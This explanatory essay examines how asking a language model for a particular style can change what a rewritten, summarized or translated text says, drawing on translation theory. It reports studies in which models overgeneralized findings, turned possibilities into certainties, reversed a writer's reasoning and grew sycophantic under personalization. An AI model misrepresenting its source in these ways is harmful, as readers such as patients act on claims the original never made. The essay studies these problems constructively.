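# How Personalizing a Language Model's Style Affects Faithfulness to the Source

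## How can a request about style change what a text says?

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to rewrite, summarize and translate texts, and they can usually choose how the result should read. For example, a user might ask for short sentences or paste in old emails for the model to imitate. Style personalization means adapting a model's output to the style that a particular user prefers or writes in. It is hard in practice to change a text's style without also changing what it says, even though style personalization in principle affects only the style.

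Suppose a medical note reads, "The drug may reduce relapses in adults under 60; two trials disagreed." A user who likes short, confident prose asks a model to rewrite the note in that style, and the model returns, "The drug cuts relapses."

The new sentence is short and confident, but its content differs from the note's in four ways. It makes a wider claim, covering anybody who takes the drug instead of only adults under 60. It expresses more certainty, because "may reduce" has become "cuts". It omits the fact that two trials disagreed. The writer's attitude has also shifted from caution to near endorsement. Deleting a few words can cause several of these changes at once, but a model can also make one without the others. For example, it could keep "may" and still drop the age limit.

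### The four changes in real outputs

All four occur in practice, often when nobody has asked for a particular style. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and that it had no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. That sentence omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim about safety, which the original conclusion does not mention. Models differed a good deal, and summaries by Anthropic's Claude models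 were not significantly broader than the originals.

"The drug cuts relapses" is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some" or "most" to limit it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate research conclusions written as generics, in the past tense, or with a hedge (a word such as "may" or "suggests" that marks a claim as uncertain). Laypeople judged the generics to be broader and more credible than most of the scientists did. So a doctor may assume limits that the invented sentence doesn't state, where a patient would not.

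Paraphrasing can make a claim sound more certain than it was in the source. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone. When the small model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the report, it gave the disease as the cause. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase could start treating a condition that the radiologist had only listed as a possibility.

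Summarizing or rewriting a text can also change the attitude it expresses. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most models changed the framing of media interviews and Amazon reviews in 14.5% to 16% of their summaries, and one small model, Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%. The models tended to tone down the praise in the reviews. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave three models student essays on self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments. One student had written that the perks do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America is not ready for such cars. Asked to fix the grammar, a Claude Haiku model kept the conclusion that the country is not ready, but deleted "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

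### Why the user may not notice

The sentence about the drug reads exactly as the user wanted, so a reader would notice the missing age limit only by comparing it with the source, and readers often skip the source. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that, in the browsing records of 900 US adults, people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), a researcher describes a survey across 27 markets in which about 4% of respondents said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the underlying news source. That figure is low largely because few people use chatbots for news. Both figures concern search and news. In other tasks, the source can be easier or harder to check, since someone who pastes in their own document has it to hand, while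 someone who asks for a translation often cannot read the original.

Readers may also misjudge how much a summary has influenced them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and said they preferred the reviews. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it as such. These participants were already sceptical about AI in general, so advising them to be sceptical would not have helped much.

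### Source, content, style and faithfulness

The source is the text whose content the output should preserve. Content covers the claims a text makes, how certainly it states them, which facts it includes, and which attitudes it attributes to whom. Style is how a text expresses its content: word choice, syntax, tone, register (the level of formality that suits an occasion), rhythm and length.

A text is faithful if its content agrees with its source, and factually accurate if it agrees with the facts, whether or not there is a source text. It can be either one without the other. If later trials showed that the invented drug works at every age, "The drug cuts relapses" would be accurate but still unfaithful to the note. A careful translation of a mistaken article is faithful but inaccurate. Peters and Chin-Yee used the same distinction. They counted a summary as overgeneralizing only if its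 claims were broader than the original's, and did not judge whether the scientists' own conclusions were sound.

### Why the line between style and content is disputed

Other researchers have drawn the line between content and style differently from these definitions. The review *Text Style Transfer* (2020) defines content as the subject matter or argument that an author wants to deliver, and style as the way the author uses language. It adds that style helps to establish the meaning of a text, which blurs the distinction. Style-transfer systems should rewrite a text in another style while preserving its content, but their builders have often treated any label that separates two collections of text as style. Sentiment became a standard "style" because it separates positive reviews from negative ones, although turning a positive review into a negative one reverses its message. *Text Style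 Transfer* calls this usage arguable.

In *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021) arrange into a hierarchy the styles that researchers have tried to transfer. They mark several as borderline because altering them loses a substantial part of the content. Even a seemingly harmless change can introduce errors. In one of their examples, an automatic rewrite from British into American English attributed a study by the BMA, the British doctors' association, to the FDA, the American drug regulator.

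*Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes two ways style and content can be entangled. In "content entanglement", a change of style adds or removes details, as when an expert's text loses technical points when it is rewritten for lay readers. In "meaning entanglement", the details stay but their meaning changes, as in the reversed review. The invented sentence about the drug shows both, since it omits the two trials and uses a stronger verb.

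Style is hard to separate from content in hedges, politeness and emphasis. A hedge sets a tone, and some writers hedge from habit or good manners, but "may" also indicates how strong the evidence is. Politeness becomes part of the content when the relation between two people matters. Troiano and colleagues illustrate a shift from formal to informal with "Please, let us know of your needs" and "What do you want?". Both ask for the same information, but only the second could offend, and it would give the reader a different view of the sender. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studies framing in news summaries, meaning how selective emphasis and omission shape people's interpretation of an event. A request for brevity forces some of this selection, and a summary can give a minor point the weight of the main one even when every sentence is true.

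Treating certainty, selection and attitude as content is therefore a choice, and it affects any count of errors. If content meant only the bare proposition, "The drug cuts relapses" might pass as a loose abridgement, and the rates of content change would be lower. The broader definition suits readers who have to act on the text, because they need the age limit and the "may".

### Four ways of personalizing style

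In the simplest method, the user or the product describes the wanted style in words, but the description may ask for more than style. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, test four style instructions, and the one for a critical style calls for "directly pointing out flaws or problems and avoiding overly balanced phrasing". A model that follows this instruction while summarizing a balanced source has to change the attitude of the text, so the request is partly at fault for the change.

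A second method gives the model examples of the user's writing, which the user pastes in or a search system fetches from stored texts. The model picks up the pattern from the prompt and is not itself changed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* that these searches usually select texts on a similar topic, so they can bring in unrelated content and give only weak evidence of how the user writes.

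Further training on a user's texts adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in its original training. To save computing power, developers often train only a small additional set of parameters for each user. Storing and managing these sets takes a lot of space and work when there are many users.

Activation steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged and instead alters its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as it writes. A developer finds a direction that separates text in the wanted style from other text and adds it to the activations at a chosen strength (the formulas appear with the evidence on steering). The example texts are a risk here too. Chen and colleagues note that a user's past texts mix style with subject matter, so a direction computed from them may retain some of both, and the model may start to imitate the user's topics.

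The methods can thus make an output unfaithful in different ways. An instruction contains none of the user's old content, but the model may apply a word like "confident" to a text's claims as well as to the rhythm of its sentences. The other three methods can learn from a person's texts, so the model may pick up the content of those texts along with their style.

### A style preference is different from a user profile

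A stored profile may hold the user's age, job, health, opinions and past conversations, whereas a preference for short, confident prose doesn't show what the user believes. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally. A user's profile *p* exists before the current query and stays the same across all of that user's queries, while a preference *r* belongs to a single query and can differ from one to the next. The same person may want a brisk summary of football news and a slow, complete one of a biopsy report. A personalized model computes its response from the query and the profile, *y* = *f*(*q*, *p*), so it has to infer the relevant preference.

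Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, also distinguish preferences about tone, length and formality from facts about the user, such as an allergy, which an evaluator can check against a record. They treat matching the style a user likes as different from imitating the user's own writing, because chatbot users mostly read answers rather than write them. In their test, an algorithm randomly assigns which kind of user prefers which kind of response, so a model cannot succeed by guessing that enthusiastic people want enthusiastic prose.

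Many studies of personalization mix style requests with information about the user, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the results. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models profiles with ten attributes, including age, health, emotional state and preferences, and tested stored memories both separately and in combination with the profiles. They report more irrelevant personal references, a narrower range of suggestions and more sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. These effects came from giving the models information about a person, and they do not show that a request for short sentences would have the same effects. The models were also answering questions, with no source text to be faithful to. Song and colleagues found that explicit style instructions could weaken the personal traits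 a model had picked up from a user's history, which is another reason to study the two separately.

### The comparison that isolates style

Research on personalized writing has often left faithfulness out. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) examine how well common metrics recognize an author's style. They set content preservation aside because, they argue, earlier work has covered it and it is "not the primary challenge". That is defensible for open-ended writing, which may have no source, but not for a summary or a translation.

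To measure the effect of a style request, a styled output has to be compared with a plain rewrite, which is the same model's paraphrase, summary or translation of the same source with no style request. Comparing it only with the source is not enough, because models alter content even without a style request. When Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. A plain rewrite still has a style of its own, even though nobody asked for one. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote 300 personal narratives under a general instruction to improve them, and all three shifted all 13 of the linguistic markers that the study tracked.

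The added change from a style request is the rate of content changes in the styled output minus the rate in the plain rewrite. Figures from Belem and colleagues illustrate this for certainty alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 altered the certainty of 48.1% of scientific findings in plain paraphrase and 74.8% when it rewrote them as newspaper reporting, an added change of 26.7 percentage points. For OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, the added change was 6.8 points. When the models simplified radiology sentences for patients, four of the five altered certainty less often than in plain paraphrase, so their added change was negative. These numbers illustrate the method more than they answer the question about personalization, because newspaper reporting and patient language are genres, not one person's taste.

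The effect of a style request is how much more often the styled output departs from the source than the same model's plain rewrite does. If the two depart equally often, the request did not make the output less faithful, though both could still be unfaithful.

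## By what standard is a translation faithful?

To measure how often a styled output departs from its source, we must first decide which departures matter. Translators have argued about this for centuries, because a translation replaces nearly every word of its source but must still count as the same text. They disagree mainly about how much authority the source should have when a reader or client wants something else.

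The argument also applies to rewriting within one language. In his 1813 lecture *On the Different Methods of Translating*, the German theologian and philosopher Friedrich Schleiermacher pointed out that we often have to translate for ourselves the words of people who speak our own language, because the same words would carry more or less weight if we said them. For example, "may" could easily carry a different weight for a doctor who writes it than for a user who likes confident prose.

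### Norms lie between rules and personal habits

Gideon Toury, an Israeli translation scholar, looked for the standard in what communities accept. In *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation* (1995), he places the social constraints on translators along a scale from near-absolute rules to pure idiosyncrasies, with norms filling the wide space between them. A norm turns a community's ideas of right and wrong into instructions for particular situations, including what people must do and what others will tolerate. Translators who ignore a norm face consequences that range from a round of revision to a damaged reputation. Constraints can move along the scale, as when a whim catches on and becomes a norm. Hermans, another translation scholar, uses "rule" for a norm that has become strong and institutionalized.

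A norm usually allows a range of behaviour, which Toury illustrates with a curve from the sociologist Jay Jackson. Suppose *x* is the share of a text that a translator leaves out, and *a*(*x*) is how strongly a group approves of leaving out that much. The group tolerates every *x* for which *a*(*x*) is above zero. The height of the curve gives the norm's intensity, and a translator conforms more closely the closer *x* is to the peak. For a contract, the curve would be tall and narrow, with its peak at *x* = 0. For film subtitles, it would be much broader, because viewers have only a few seconds to read each line.

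On Toury's scale, one user's taste for short, confident prose is an idiosyncrasy. He describes the extreme case as a group of one, but adds that idiosyncrasies are often personal ways of acting on a more general attitude. A user with unusual taste in sentences may still expect, like most people, a rewritten medical note to keep its warnings.

### Adequacy, acceptability and the smaller decisions

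A translation has to work as a text in its own language and represent a text in another, and these demands often conflict. Toury calls the basic choice between them the initial norm. Translators who follow the norms of the source aim at adequacy, and those who follow the norms of the receiving culture aim at acceptability. "Adequacy" here means closeness to the source, not being "good enough". Toury expects compromises, and translators need not make the same choice in every sentence. For example, a translator might keep a novel's foreign forms of address but convert its kilometres into miles.

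More specific norms guide the rest of the work. Preliminary norms concern which texts a culture chooses to translate, and whether it accepts translations made from other translations. Operational norms guide decisions made while translating, and include matricial and textual-linguistic norms. Matricial norms govern how much of the source appears, in what order and with what divisions, while textual-linguistic norms govern the wording. In the invented note ("The drug may reduce relapses in adults under 60; two trials disagreed"), leaving out the two trials is a matricial decision, and replacing "may reduce" with "cuts" is a textual-linguistic one.

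Even a translator who aims at strict adequacy has to make some departures from the source, called obligatory shifts. English uses "you" for friends and strangers alike, but a French translator usually has to choose between "tu" and "vous", which specifies how close two people are where the English left it open. Other shifts are optional, such as replacing the medical note's semicolon with a full stop or leaving out the two trials, since a French translator could keep both. Toury holds that optional shifts tend to make up the majority in any human translation, so grammar can account for only a minority of the departures. He also notes that translators can usually carry out an obligatory shift in more than one way. Norms, for example, guide the choice between "tu" and "vous" that French grammar requires.

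Toury concludes that norms determine what type and degree of equivalence a translation has with its source. Researchers therefore have to find out what a given community counted as equivalent, instead of holding every translation to one fixed standard. He recommends studying both the translations and what translators, publishers and critics say about them. He trusts the translations more, because the statements come from interested parties and tend to be attempts to persuade. Translators may also have no written standard to cite. When *How are translation norms negotiated?* asked institutional translators in China whether they had ever received clear guidance on translating official documents, one called their approach "my strategy. But not a written rule". Another answered, "It depends on what kind of faithfulness you want to pursue".

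### From what translators do to what they should do

Toury's method poses a problem for judging accuracy. He treats the frequency of a shift as a sign of how strong the norm behind it is, although he warns against taking this too far. If summarizers regularly turned cautious findings into general claims, a researcher could conclude that they were following a norm, but this wouldn't help a patient who relied on those summaries.

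In *From 'Is' to 'Ought'* (1993), Andrew Chesterman argues that norms can be used to evaluate translations as well as describe them. He separates professional norms, which concern the process of translating, from expectancy norms, which concern what likely readers expect of the finished text. Of the three professional norms, the accountability norm covers the translator's responsibility to the people involved. The communication norm requires the translator to help those people understand one another as well as the situation allows, and the relation norm requires an appropriate likeness between the translation and its source.

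A user who asks for short, confident prose changes the expectancy norms, because the writer now follows one reader's wishes instead of guessing what readers in general expect. The request doesn't change the relation norm, so the doctor's note still needs the same likeness to its source, even if its reader prefers shorter sentences. The appropriate likeness does depend on the kind of text. A translated contract needs all of its clauses, while the translator of an advertisement may be free to replace everything except the product.

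Chesterman relies on competent professionals to establish the norms. This works better for court translation, which has an established profession, than for a chatbot that rewrites private emails. Professionals also have several ideals to choose from. In *Proposal for a Hieronymic Oath* (2017), Chesterman describes four models of translation ethics, based on representation, service, communication and norms, and finds them incompatible in several respects. For example, a translator who makes a text more confident to serve a client may misrepresent its author.

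### Purpose and loyalty

Hans Vermeer, who founded skopos theory in Germany in the late 1970s, gave priority to the purpose of the translation (*skopos* is Greek for "purpose"). Schäffner, in *Skopos theory*, gives Vermeer's rule as the formula IA(Trl) = *f*(Sk), which means that translating, like any other human action, is a function of its purpose. A translation must first serve the purpose defined by the client's needs, then make sense to its intended readers, and only then keep some relationship with its source. Vermeer held that no source has only one correct translation, so every commission should state a purpose, at least implicitly. A user's prompt can serve as such a commission, and researchers have begun to test prompts that state a translation's purpose.

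Vermeer considered staying close to the source a legitimate purpose, so he didn't mean that all translation should be loose. In *Grundlegung einer allgemeinen Translationstheorie* (1984), Reiß and Vermeer treat translations that must do the same job as their source as a special case of the general theory. A version of the medical note for another doctor would fall under this case and need the age limit, but Vermeer's rules might allow a version for an advertisement to omit it.

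Among the theory's critics, the translation scholar Anthony Pym accused it of producing mercenaries who would fight for any purpose that paid them. Christiane Nord, a German translator and scholar, quotes the charge in *Function plus Loyalty* (2007) and answers it from within the theory. She agrees that purpose should guide a translator's methods, but adds a duty of loyalty. She uses "fidelity" for a relation between two texts and "loyalty" for the translator's responsibility to the author, the client and the readers. Loyalty rules out purposes that would turn the author's intentions into their opposite. The translator doesn't have to do whatever each party expects, since their expectations may conflict, but must explain any methods that would surprise them. Nord had already argued in *Scopos, loyalty, and translational conventions* (1991) that conventions determine what readers expect of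 a translation, so a translator who breaks one without saying so deceives them.

A translation can serve its purpose and still be disloyal. In *Manipulation and Loyalty in Functional Translation*, Nord discusses *En Cuba*, by the Nicaraguan priest Ernesto Cardenal. Cardenal admired Fidel Castro's government and dedicated the book to Castro and the Cuban people. The 1972 German edition omitted the dedication and read like a fairly objective travel report, which may have suited a West German publisher nervous about a pro-Communist author. Nord objects that German readers would think Cardenal was critical of Castro, and that Cardenal could not check the translation.

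Nord's defence of another German translation is less convincing. Fullat, a Spanish writer on education, wrote that the positivism of certain philosophers made him vomit. His translators changed this to "hard to bear" because they thought the cruder phrase would ruin his credibility with German academics. They also believed he would have insisted on the literal version if asked. Nord considers this loyal to the author though not faithful to his text. But Fullat chose the phrase to show how strong his disgust was, and German readers received a milder opinion than the one he held. By Nord's own principle, the translators should have explained the change to those readers.

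### Moving the reader or moving the writer

In Schleiermacher's terms, Fullat's translators had moved the writer toward the reader. Schleiermacher thought a translator could either do this or move the reader toward the writer, and that anyone who mixed the two methods would probably fail to bring writer and reader together. Pym (1995), in *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*, notes that many later theories echo this choice. In Toury's initial norm, moving the reader corresponds roughly to adequacy and moving the writer to acceptability. Style personalization moves the writer a long way toward one particular reader's habits.

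Schleiermacher preferred to move the reader toward the author, because a writer's thoughts take shape in his own language. Some translators, he observed, wanted a Roman author to sound as if he had written in German. To know what he would have written, the translator would have to remove everything Latin had contributed to his thinking and add everything a life spent speaking German would have contributed. Nobody can do this, so the translator ends up altering the content. A translator of philosophy has to rebuild the author's system out of concepts that don't match the originals. In a comedy, the translator has to cut or replace the lines that make no sense in German.

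Schleiermacher was writing about scholarship and the arts, however. He assigned business dealings to interpreters and thought them simpler because their words refer to obvious objects and external facts. "Adults under 60," for example, means the same thing in brisk prose as in slow prose. If he is right, a style request should endanger the content of a personal essay more than that of an invoice.

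Lawrence Venuti, an American translator and scholar, objects to moving the writer for a different reason, which is that readers can't see it happening. In *The Translator's Invisibility*, first published in 1995, he collects decades of British and American book reviews and finds that critics who mention a translation at all usually praise it as fluent ("crisp", "elegant") or fault it as "wooden" or "clunky". They rarely discuss accuracy. In 2001, Penguin Classics advertised a new *Anna Karenina* with a critic's remark that it read so naturally "that you forget it is a translation", and didn't name the translators. In *Genealogies of Translation Theory* (1991), Venuti argues that fluency hides how thoroughly a translator has rewritten a text, usually in the name of fidelity. Venuti's remedy is a deliberately non-fluent style that draws attention to the translator and to the foreignness of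 the source (Munday, 2016).

The objection explains why readers miss changes, but a fluent translation can still preserve every claim. Clumsy translations can also be wrong, and a reviewer in Venuti's collection complained of one that was "often wooden, occasionally careless or inaccurate". Venuti also concedes that readers judge what looks foreign by the values of their own culture. Venuti suggests changing "bent toward a foreign likeness", in an English translation of Schleiermacher, to "toward a foreign likeness bent", which would follow the German syntax and feel more foreign. But it feels foreign partly because it is archaic English. Readers who notice strange wording may realize that somebody has reworked the text, but they won't know what changed. Strange wording is also not what a user who asked for smooth prose wanted. A short note listing the changes, in keeping with Nord's duty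 to explain, would serve that user better.

### If the purpose sets the standard, can any change be unfaithful?

A skopos theorist can answer that a translation fails when it defeats its purpose. If a doctor wants a brief version of the note in order to choose a treatment, "The drug cuts relapses" is a bad version even though it is brief.

The source text is a less certain standard than it seems, because someone has to interpret it before comparing a translation with it. In one of Nord's examples, the Greek word *porneia* in the New Testament means prostitution, adultery, incest or marriage with heathens, depending on the passage. A translator who always writes "fornication" is consistent with the Greek wording but misreports some of the passages.

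This defence fails when the purpose itself requires a misleading text. If an advertiser orders a confident version of the note, a translator who supplies one has fulfilled the purpose and can also satisfy Vermeer's fidelity rule, which requires only some relationship with the source. Werner Koller, a critic of the theory, replies that every translation must be judged against its source, whatever its purpose, and that anything looser is adaptation. Skopos theorists prefer a wide definition of translation because translators routinely paraphrase and explain. Under either definition, a reader who takes the advertisement to be an accurate report of the note is still misled.

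The disagreement is easier to handle if one asks separately whether the content changed and whether the change was acceptable. The first question requires comparing the text with its source, while the second depends on the purpose, the author's intentions and what readers expected. Leaving out an advertisement's age limit changes the content, even if the advertiser is happy with the omission.

A German translation of a novel by the Finnish writer Arto Paasilinna illustrates the difference. As Chesterman recounts in *Translation Ethics* (2018), the novel's hero is born on 20 April, Hitler's birthday. The translator, Stefan Moster, feared that German readers would take the book for neo-Nazi propaganda, so he changed the date to 19 April. He told the publisher but not Paasilinna, and later explained his reasons in public. Chesterman respects the decision to remove the date, but asks why Moster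 didn't write "in the spring" instead. That would have omitted the detail rather than replacing it with a false one. The change also removed what was probably a private joke, which Moster may not have foreseen, since 20 April was Paasilinna's own birthday too. Even if Moster acted responsibly, as Chesterman believes, he changed the novel's content.

### If the source sets the standard, can a reader's preference count?

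Chesterman writes that early Bible translators worked as literally as they could to avoid any risk of altering the word of God. Even someone who takes the source as the only standard can leave room for a reader's preferences, because the source often leaves choices open. The medical note could be one sentence or two, for example, and "may reduce" could become "may lower". Users can choose between these options without changing the note's meaning.

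Critics who stress form would answer that translators have fewer choices than this suggests. Mary Snell-Hornby, for instance, has argued that style is highly important in literary texts and that skopos theory needs some rethinking before it can fully apply to them. Splitting a sentence in a poem or a carefully built argument may lose something the author meant to convey, though it probably won't in a radiology report.

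Some readers can't follow a close translation, so their preference for a freer one is closer to a need. Nord and the biblical scholar Klaus Berger faced this problem in their German New Testament of 1999. In the Epistle of James, they added phrases such as "But the same is true of the opposite", because modern readers tend to miss how the images of birth connect the verses. Nord maintains that these phrases guide readers without adding to the message. By a strict comparison, they would be additions, though helpful ones, since they state a connection that other translations leave readers to work out. Nord and Berger were more careful elsewhere in the passage, where they put the inserted word "new" in square brackets.

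The translators also chose between two readings of a verse in the Gospel of John, in which the darkness either fails to understand the light or fails to overcome it. Nord argues that lay readers can't make this choice themselves, but that the translator has to disclose and justify it, for instance in a footnote. Otherwise, readers would assume that the verse's meaning is settled.

### What an evaluator should record

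An evaluator should state which standard applies before looking at any outputs, because it is easy to adjust a standard afterwards to fit the results. The evaluator should also state what the text is for, what its readers expect and how much omission they would tolerate. Every omission from a translated consent form counts as an error, but readers of a summary expect omissions, so the evaluator has to specify which facts the summary must keep.

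Obligatory shifts, the changes that the target language's grammar forces, should not count as errors. Comparing the styled translation with a plain one already cancels most of them, since both must follow the same grammar. When a model rewrites an English text in English, nearly all shifts are optional. A word limit can also force omissions, but these result from the user's request and should count as change added by personalization.

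Optional shifts need sorting by kind, since many are harmless. The medical note allows at least the following:

| Optional shift | Norms that govern it | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|
| Split the sentence at the semicolon | Matricial | None |
| Write "may lower" for "may reduce" | Textual-linguistic | None |
| Leave out "in adults under 60" | Matricial | Wider claim |
| Leave out the two trials | Matricial | Missing evidence |
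| Write "reduces" for "may reduce" | Textual-linguistic | More certainty |
| Call the drug "promising" | Matricial (an addition) | More favourable attitude |

Toury warns that the borders between these kinds are not clear-cut. If a translator moves a phrase, one evaluator may record a single change of place, while another records two changes, an omission and an addition. Evaluators therefore have to agree in advance on how to count such cases.

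## How is a translator's own voice found in a translation?

An evaluator who has sorted the shifts in a translation may still not know who is responsible for them. Many shifts follow norms that most translators share, but some come from the individual translator's habits. Translation scholars call the traces of that individual the translator's voice. They look for it in passages where the translator has plainly intervened and in small habits that recur from book to book.

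### The second voice in a translated story

In *The translator's voice in translated narrative* (1996), Hermans argues that a translated story always has a second voice besides the narrator's, the translator's, which readers tend to ignore. Hermans writes that when Boris Yeltsin speaks through an interpreter, we want to know what Yeltsin has to say, and we notice the interpreter's voice only as a minor distraction. Hermans thinks that literary theorists have overlooked the translator too, because people like to believe that every text has a single, identifiable speaker.

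The second voice becomes noticeable when a translator explains something for new readers. O'Sullivan (2003), in *Narratology meets Translation Studies*, mentions an American children's book whose German translation includes an explanation that Thanksgiving is a harvest festival in November. American readers would hardly need this explanation, so it must come from the translator. The voice also shows when a text refers to its own language. In English editions of the *Discourse on Method*, Descartes explains in English why he is writing in French. A translator may also have to intervene when a phrase serves several purposes at once and no equivalent can serve them all, as with a pun on a character's name. Hermans calls this "contextual overdetermination". He demonstrates these situations with translations of the Dutch novel *Max Havelaar* (1860).

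Such passages prove that a translator was at work in them, but Hermans's claim covers the rest of the book too. Kenny and Winters (2020), in *Machine translation, ethics and the literary translator’s voice*, reason that if the translator's presence suddenly becomes noticeable, it must have been there all along. This is true in the sense that the translator chose every word, but it doesn't help an evaluator tell which words another translator would also have chosen.

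In *There Is Always a Teller In a Tale*, a companion piece to Hermans's essay, Schiavi gives a theoretical account of the translator's voice. Literary theorists distinguish the living author from the implied author, the idea of the author that readers take away from the book. The implied reader is the audience that the book presupposes. A translator first reads the book as its original audience would, then rewrites it for people with a different language and background knowledge. The translation therefore has a different implied reader. The original author did not create that reader, so Schiavi posits an implied translator who did.

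O'Sullivan adds that the translator's voice can enter the story itself. In Astrid Lindgren's *Pippi Långstrump*, Pippi finds pistols in a chest, fires them and offers them to her friends, who gladly accept. In a German translation, she puts them back and says they are not right for children, although she made fun of such moralizing earlier. The change gives Pippi an opinion she doesn't hold in the original. O'Sullivan suggests that post-war Germany did not want to encourage its children to use weapons, so the new line may reflect what Toury calls a norm rather than one person's idea.

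### Habits that recur from book to book

In *Towards a Methodology for Investigating the Style of a Literary Translator* (2000), the translation scholar Mona Baker compared a translator's style to a thumbprint and looked for it in recurring patterns of language rather than one-off interventions. One altered scene cannot show whether the translator or the publisher was responsible, but a habit that turns up in ten books might. The paper's epigraph tells of a well-known Czech author who replied, "No, I've changed my translator," when someone complained that he had changed his style.

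Her method starts with several translations by the same person. The researcher measures features that writers rarely monitor, such as sentence length, and compares the figures with those for another translator. A pattern may also come from the original author, the source language or the genre, so the researcher attributes to the translator only what these can't explain.

Baker compared two translators into English, Peter Bush, who works from Spanish and Portuguese, and Peter Clark, who works from Arabic. She measured their average sentence length and their type/token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The drug helps when the drug works" has seven words, five of them different, so its ratio is 5/7, or about 0.71. Saldanha (2020) reports in *The Translator* that the two men's figures differed sharply, but Baker could not say why, because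 they had translated different books from different languages and either difference might explain the gap. Zhang (2021) notes that Baker herself doubted whether anyone could attribute a set of features "totally and unambiguously" to a translator. Programs that identify authors by their most common words have the same difficulty, and in one test they grouped translations by author instead of by translator.

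Saldanha (2005), in *Style of translation*, reduced the problem by including the originals and by comparing Bush with Margaret Jull Costa, who also translates from Spanish and Portuguese. Jull Costa used more italics for emphasis than Bush, and more than is usual in translations from Portuguese. Bush kept more words in the source language. Saldanha also interviewed the translators and concluded that their habits partly reflect how they see their role towards their readers. Jull Costa, for instance, puts readability first.

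The interviews also showed that some small habits are deliberate. Bush often leaves out the optional "that" in sentences such as "She said that he had left", and he told Saldanha that he pays particular attention to this. Spanish requires the equivalent word, so a careless English translation ends up with too many "that"s. Baker had looked for style mainly in habits beyond a writer's conscious control.

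Saldanha (2011) defines a translator's style as a coherent pattern that is recognizable across several translations, differs from other translators' work and serves some function. A pattern doesn't count if the author's style or the constraints of the language fully explain it. Kenny and Winters (2024), in *Customization, Personalization and Style in Literary Machine Translation*, object that a habit can be a translator's own even if another translator shares it. Sun, in *Towards a more comprehensive theoretical framework for translator style*, agrees and adds that a translator's habits can change over a career.

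In *Style and Ideology in Translation* (2008), Jeremy Munday looked for the causes of translators' choices in their lives. He connected some of Gregory Rabassa's playful wording with the speech of Rabassa's daughter Clara. He also found that Harriet de Onís, who translated Latin American writers during the Cold War, shifted the evaluations in their texts in line with her own ideology. Shifting an evaluation changes the content, because readers will attribute the translator's attitude to the author, whereas playful wording may leave the content unchanged.

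### Telling the translator's habits from the author's

A researcher who looks only at translations can easily mistake an author's habit for a translator's. If Bush's sentences are long, that may be because he translated authors who write long ones.

Two German translations of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Beautiful and Damned* show the risk of judging a translator's voice from the translation alone. Hans-Christian Oeser and Renate Orth-Guttmann each published one in 1998. Marion Winters found that Oeser repeated reporting verbs such as *sagte* ("said") more often, while Orth-Guttmann varied them because, as she told Winters, German readers dislike the repetition. Oeser was following Fitzgerald's English, but the repetition would look like his own habit to someone who read only the German. Winters thought Orth-Guttmann's more varied verbs emphasized the characters' emotions enough to influence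 what readers think of them.

Wallaert, in *The Elephant in the Dark*, criticizes Winters for choosing to study reporting verbs without reference to a reading of the novel or its translations, and argues that a translator's style may lie in the unique choices that counting leaves out. This matters for checking faithfulness, because a rare change can do more damage than a frequent one. For example, Moster changed the birthday of Paasilinna's hero only once, and no count of his habits would have found that change.

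Zhang's study of Julia Lovell, who translates Chinese fiction into English, combines several of these checks. Zhang first compares three English versions of the same 17 Lu Xun stories with one another and with the Chinese. The shared source makes it easier to separate Lovell's choices from Lu Xun's. Zhang then checks whether the same habits persist across all eight of Lovell's translations, and compares those translations with 18 books by seven other translators.

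Comparing a translation with its source can also show that a habit of wording has changed the content. The American writer Raymond Carver joins actions with just "and" and reports speech with just "say", so readers have to guess at motives and tone. In one story, a man steps out of the way and a couple get into a car. Pillière points out in *Style and Voice* that in the French version he steps aside to let them pass, which gives him a motive. In another story, a husband "says" not to answer the telephone, but in the French version he orders it. Because two different translators made these changes, the changes may reflect a French preference for explicit links and varied verbs more than either translator's voice.

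### When a translator edits a machine's draft

Kenny and Winters used Oeser's well-documented habits to find out what happens to a translator's voice when a machine writes the first draft. They ran a 1,370-word chapter of *The Beautiful and Damned* through the translation system DeepL and asked Oeser to edit the result to his usual standard, without consulting his 1998 version. They then compared the edited text with the 1998 version on three of his habits: opening a sentence with something other than its subject, making dialogue colloquial and choosing elevated words.

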